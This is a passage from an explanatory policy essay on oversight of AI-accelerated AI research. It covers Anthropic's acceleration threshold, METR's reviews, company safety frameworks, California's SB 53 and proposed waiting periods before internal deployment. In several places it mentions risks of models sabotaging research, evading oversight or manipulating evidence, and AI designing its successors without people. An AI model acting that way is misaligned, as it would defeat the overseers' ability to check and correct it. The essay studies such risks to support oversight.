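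Basing the decision on expectations is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for certainty would act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

The threshold is also harder to apply than "twice as fast" suggests. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress both with the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI and with the rate it would expect now without such help. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so the current rate would be only 1.67 times the rate without AI. METR's central figures would therefore meet or nearly meet the threshold on the first comparison, but not on the second.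 On the stricter second comparison, the estimates are too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it had.

### What outside reviewers could change

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The employee survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is close to what the company described in November.

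METR had access to a private version of the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

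The public could not judge this dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research might spread the danger it describes. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had seen more than it could publish.

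This kind of review is more independent than anything in AIGA, where the agent supplies its own test results. But METR only advised, and Anthropic still made the decision. Separating the proposer from the approver would require giving someone outside the company, or at least outside the research teams, the power to refuse approval.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September, both before the acceleration METR measured. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so the table compares rules written at different times.

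| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an evaluation | Risk reports on its current models, such as those of February and August 2026 | A new frontier model for release, a major advance in agents, or a change that makes the old report inapplicable | Regular tests meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, including the risk of sabotage by models used inside the company | Yes, for significant agents that substantially advance capabilities | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach a threshold for AI research |
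| Who decides? | The company, with outside review of its risk reports | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What happens at the threshold for AI research? | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment | Stronger security at the "high" level, and a halt to development at "critical" until safeguards are specified | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

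A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The thresholds also differ. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "high" level if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a twofold acceleration, so OpenAI could reach it long before its own rules required a halt.

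Earlier frameworks relied more on numerical triggers. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning. DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. These triggers were crude, but they meant nobody had to judge whether a change was important before testing it. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration.

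The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

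Anthropic's plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and a state it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic would then log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop using its models for research.

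The main triggers in every framework in the table concern a model's capabilities or the pace of progress, so they can miss a flaw that a successor inherits without becoming more capable. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread through training examples that earlier models had written, and no capability test would have caught it. Comprehensive logs would address this weakness by letting investigators trace such a habit to its source. But if Claude also searches the logs, it may overlook the same problems it missed while doing the work. Anthropic recommends that the industry require very high standards of evidence at this stage, because AI systems may have manipulated the evidence.

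### California's law and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some of these promises enforceable since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when it releases the model. The law leaves the definition of a substantial modification largely to the developer, whose framework must explain how it decides, while the EU's AI Act defines the term in law, though unclearly.

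Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, so a successor used only by the company's researchers doesn't require a public report. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. At Anthropic's current pace, three months would bring roughly six months of normal progress.

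Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Such evaluators could also register successor models and check when testing of each one began.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would go further. Besides embedded evaluators, the proposal includes risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people.

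### A waiting period before internal use

Testing a successor before public release is too late if it has already spent months helping to build the next model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument early and called for safety work throughout development. The gap between internal and public models has since become large. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's data to estimate that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index.

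In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal deployment. The developer would compute a fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights and file it with an auditor. For a fixed period, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could stop, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, solely to respond to that emergency.

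The developer could continue training the model during the wait. Wang rejects a ban on further training because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints, and because algorithms would still improve during the pause, allowing a bigger jump when training resumed.

Suppose a company files a checkpoint every week and must wait 30 days before using each one. Its researchers would then always be using a model between 30 and 37 days old, so the wait creates a constant lag but does not stop research between models.

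Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days, according to Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, and that METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. A 14-day wait includes only ten business days, so Anthropic would have to test earlier checkpoints or accept less thorough tests. Wang expects the wait to lengthen because problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents take time to appear, as did the sudden collapse of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

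Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require AI companies to release each model to the public for 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users find faults that internal testers miss, as OpenAI learned within days of releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Brinton also wants companies to do research only with models they have released. But a model could be too dangerous for the public because it helps people make weapons, yet safe enough for vetted employees. Under these rules, the company would have to give up using that model for research or release it despite the danger.

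Delaying only a model's public release may be worse than doing nothing, because the company's researchers keep using the model to make progress while outsiders can't examine it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the company also slows development and internal use.

### What the delay would buy

Gould and Bostock put the waiting periods into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and these delays are much shorter than that. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the reasoning holds as long as the older AI model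 is nearly as useful as the new one.

This objection is strong against a waiting period meant to slow AI down, but much weaker against one meant to give time for tests. If testers find a dangerous fault on day 20, the model never helps build its successor, which is a benefit even if superintelligence arrives only a few weeks later than it would have. To secure that benefit, the test results have to determine whether the company can use the model. A rule that set only a number of days would let the company proceed with a model that had failed its tests, so the rule should also keep such a model out of use after the last day.

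Competition is a harder problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that rivals will beat it if it doesn't. He concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A law covering every American developer would remove much of the domestic disadvantage of slowing down, but it would not bind developers in China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants an international agreement and an early pause in AI research. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

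This dispute matters less when the wait is short. A company with a lead of several months could wait 37 days and still be ahead. Testing also protects it from building on a model that sabotages its work or has to be withdrawn. A 90-day wait would be much harder to justify to a company whose rival was only three months behind.

### Which changes start a new wait

A rule based on fingerprints clearly identifies a changed model, since altering even one number in the weights produces a new fingerprint. But it also requires the same wait for a small repair as for a new generation of model. Exempting "sufficiently similar" checkpoints would save time, but a tiny change to the weights can have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model did.

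Wang applies the rule to a model family only when one of its checkpoints becomes substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so that it doesn't cover every minor model. As with Lonkar's fixed reference version, a company couldn't escape the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models, because a model would become the new point of comparison only after it had waited. Models below a minimum capability level would not have to wait, and companies that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The weak point is that the developer makes the first judgement about capability and might not notice a new ability until after the model is in use.

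Fingerprinting only the weights leaves a larger gap because it misses changes to the scaffold, meaning the tools, memory and control code around the model. A new scaffold can make the same model much more useful for research without triggering a waiting period. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold similarly made an unchanged model far better at programming. An auditor should therefore also require tests when a scaffold substantially improves a model's performance on AI research, as the EU's Code of Practice does for new tools that materially change what a model can do.

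The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The first piece in its series on the subject, Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to do this and which arrangements of people and AI systems call for stronger safeguards. That approach would sort research systems by how they work, so it would catch a model that runs its own training experiments even if its weights were old. It would also require regulators to examine a company's research process, and a fingerprint of the model would not help them do that. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is developing guidance with companies and researchers. Its organisers see broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.
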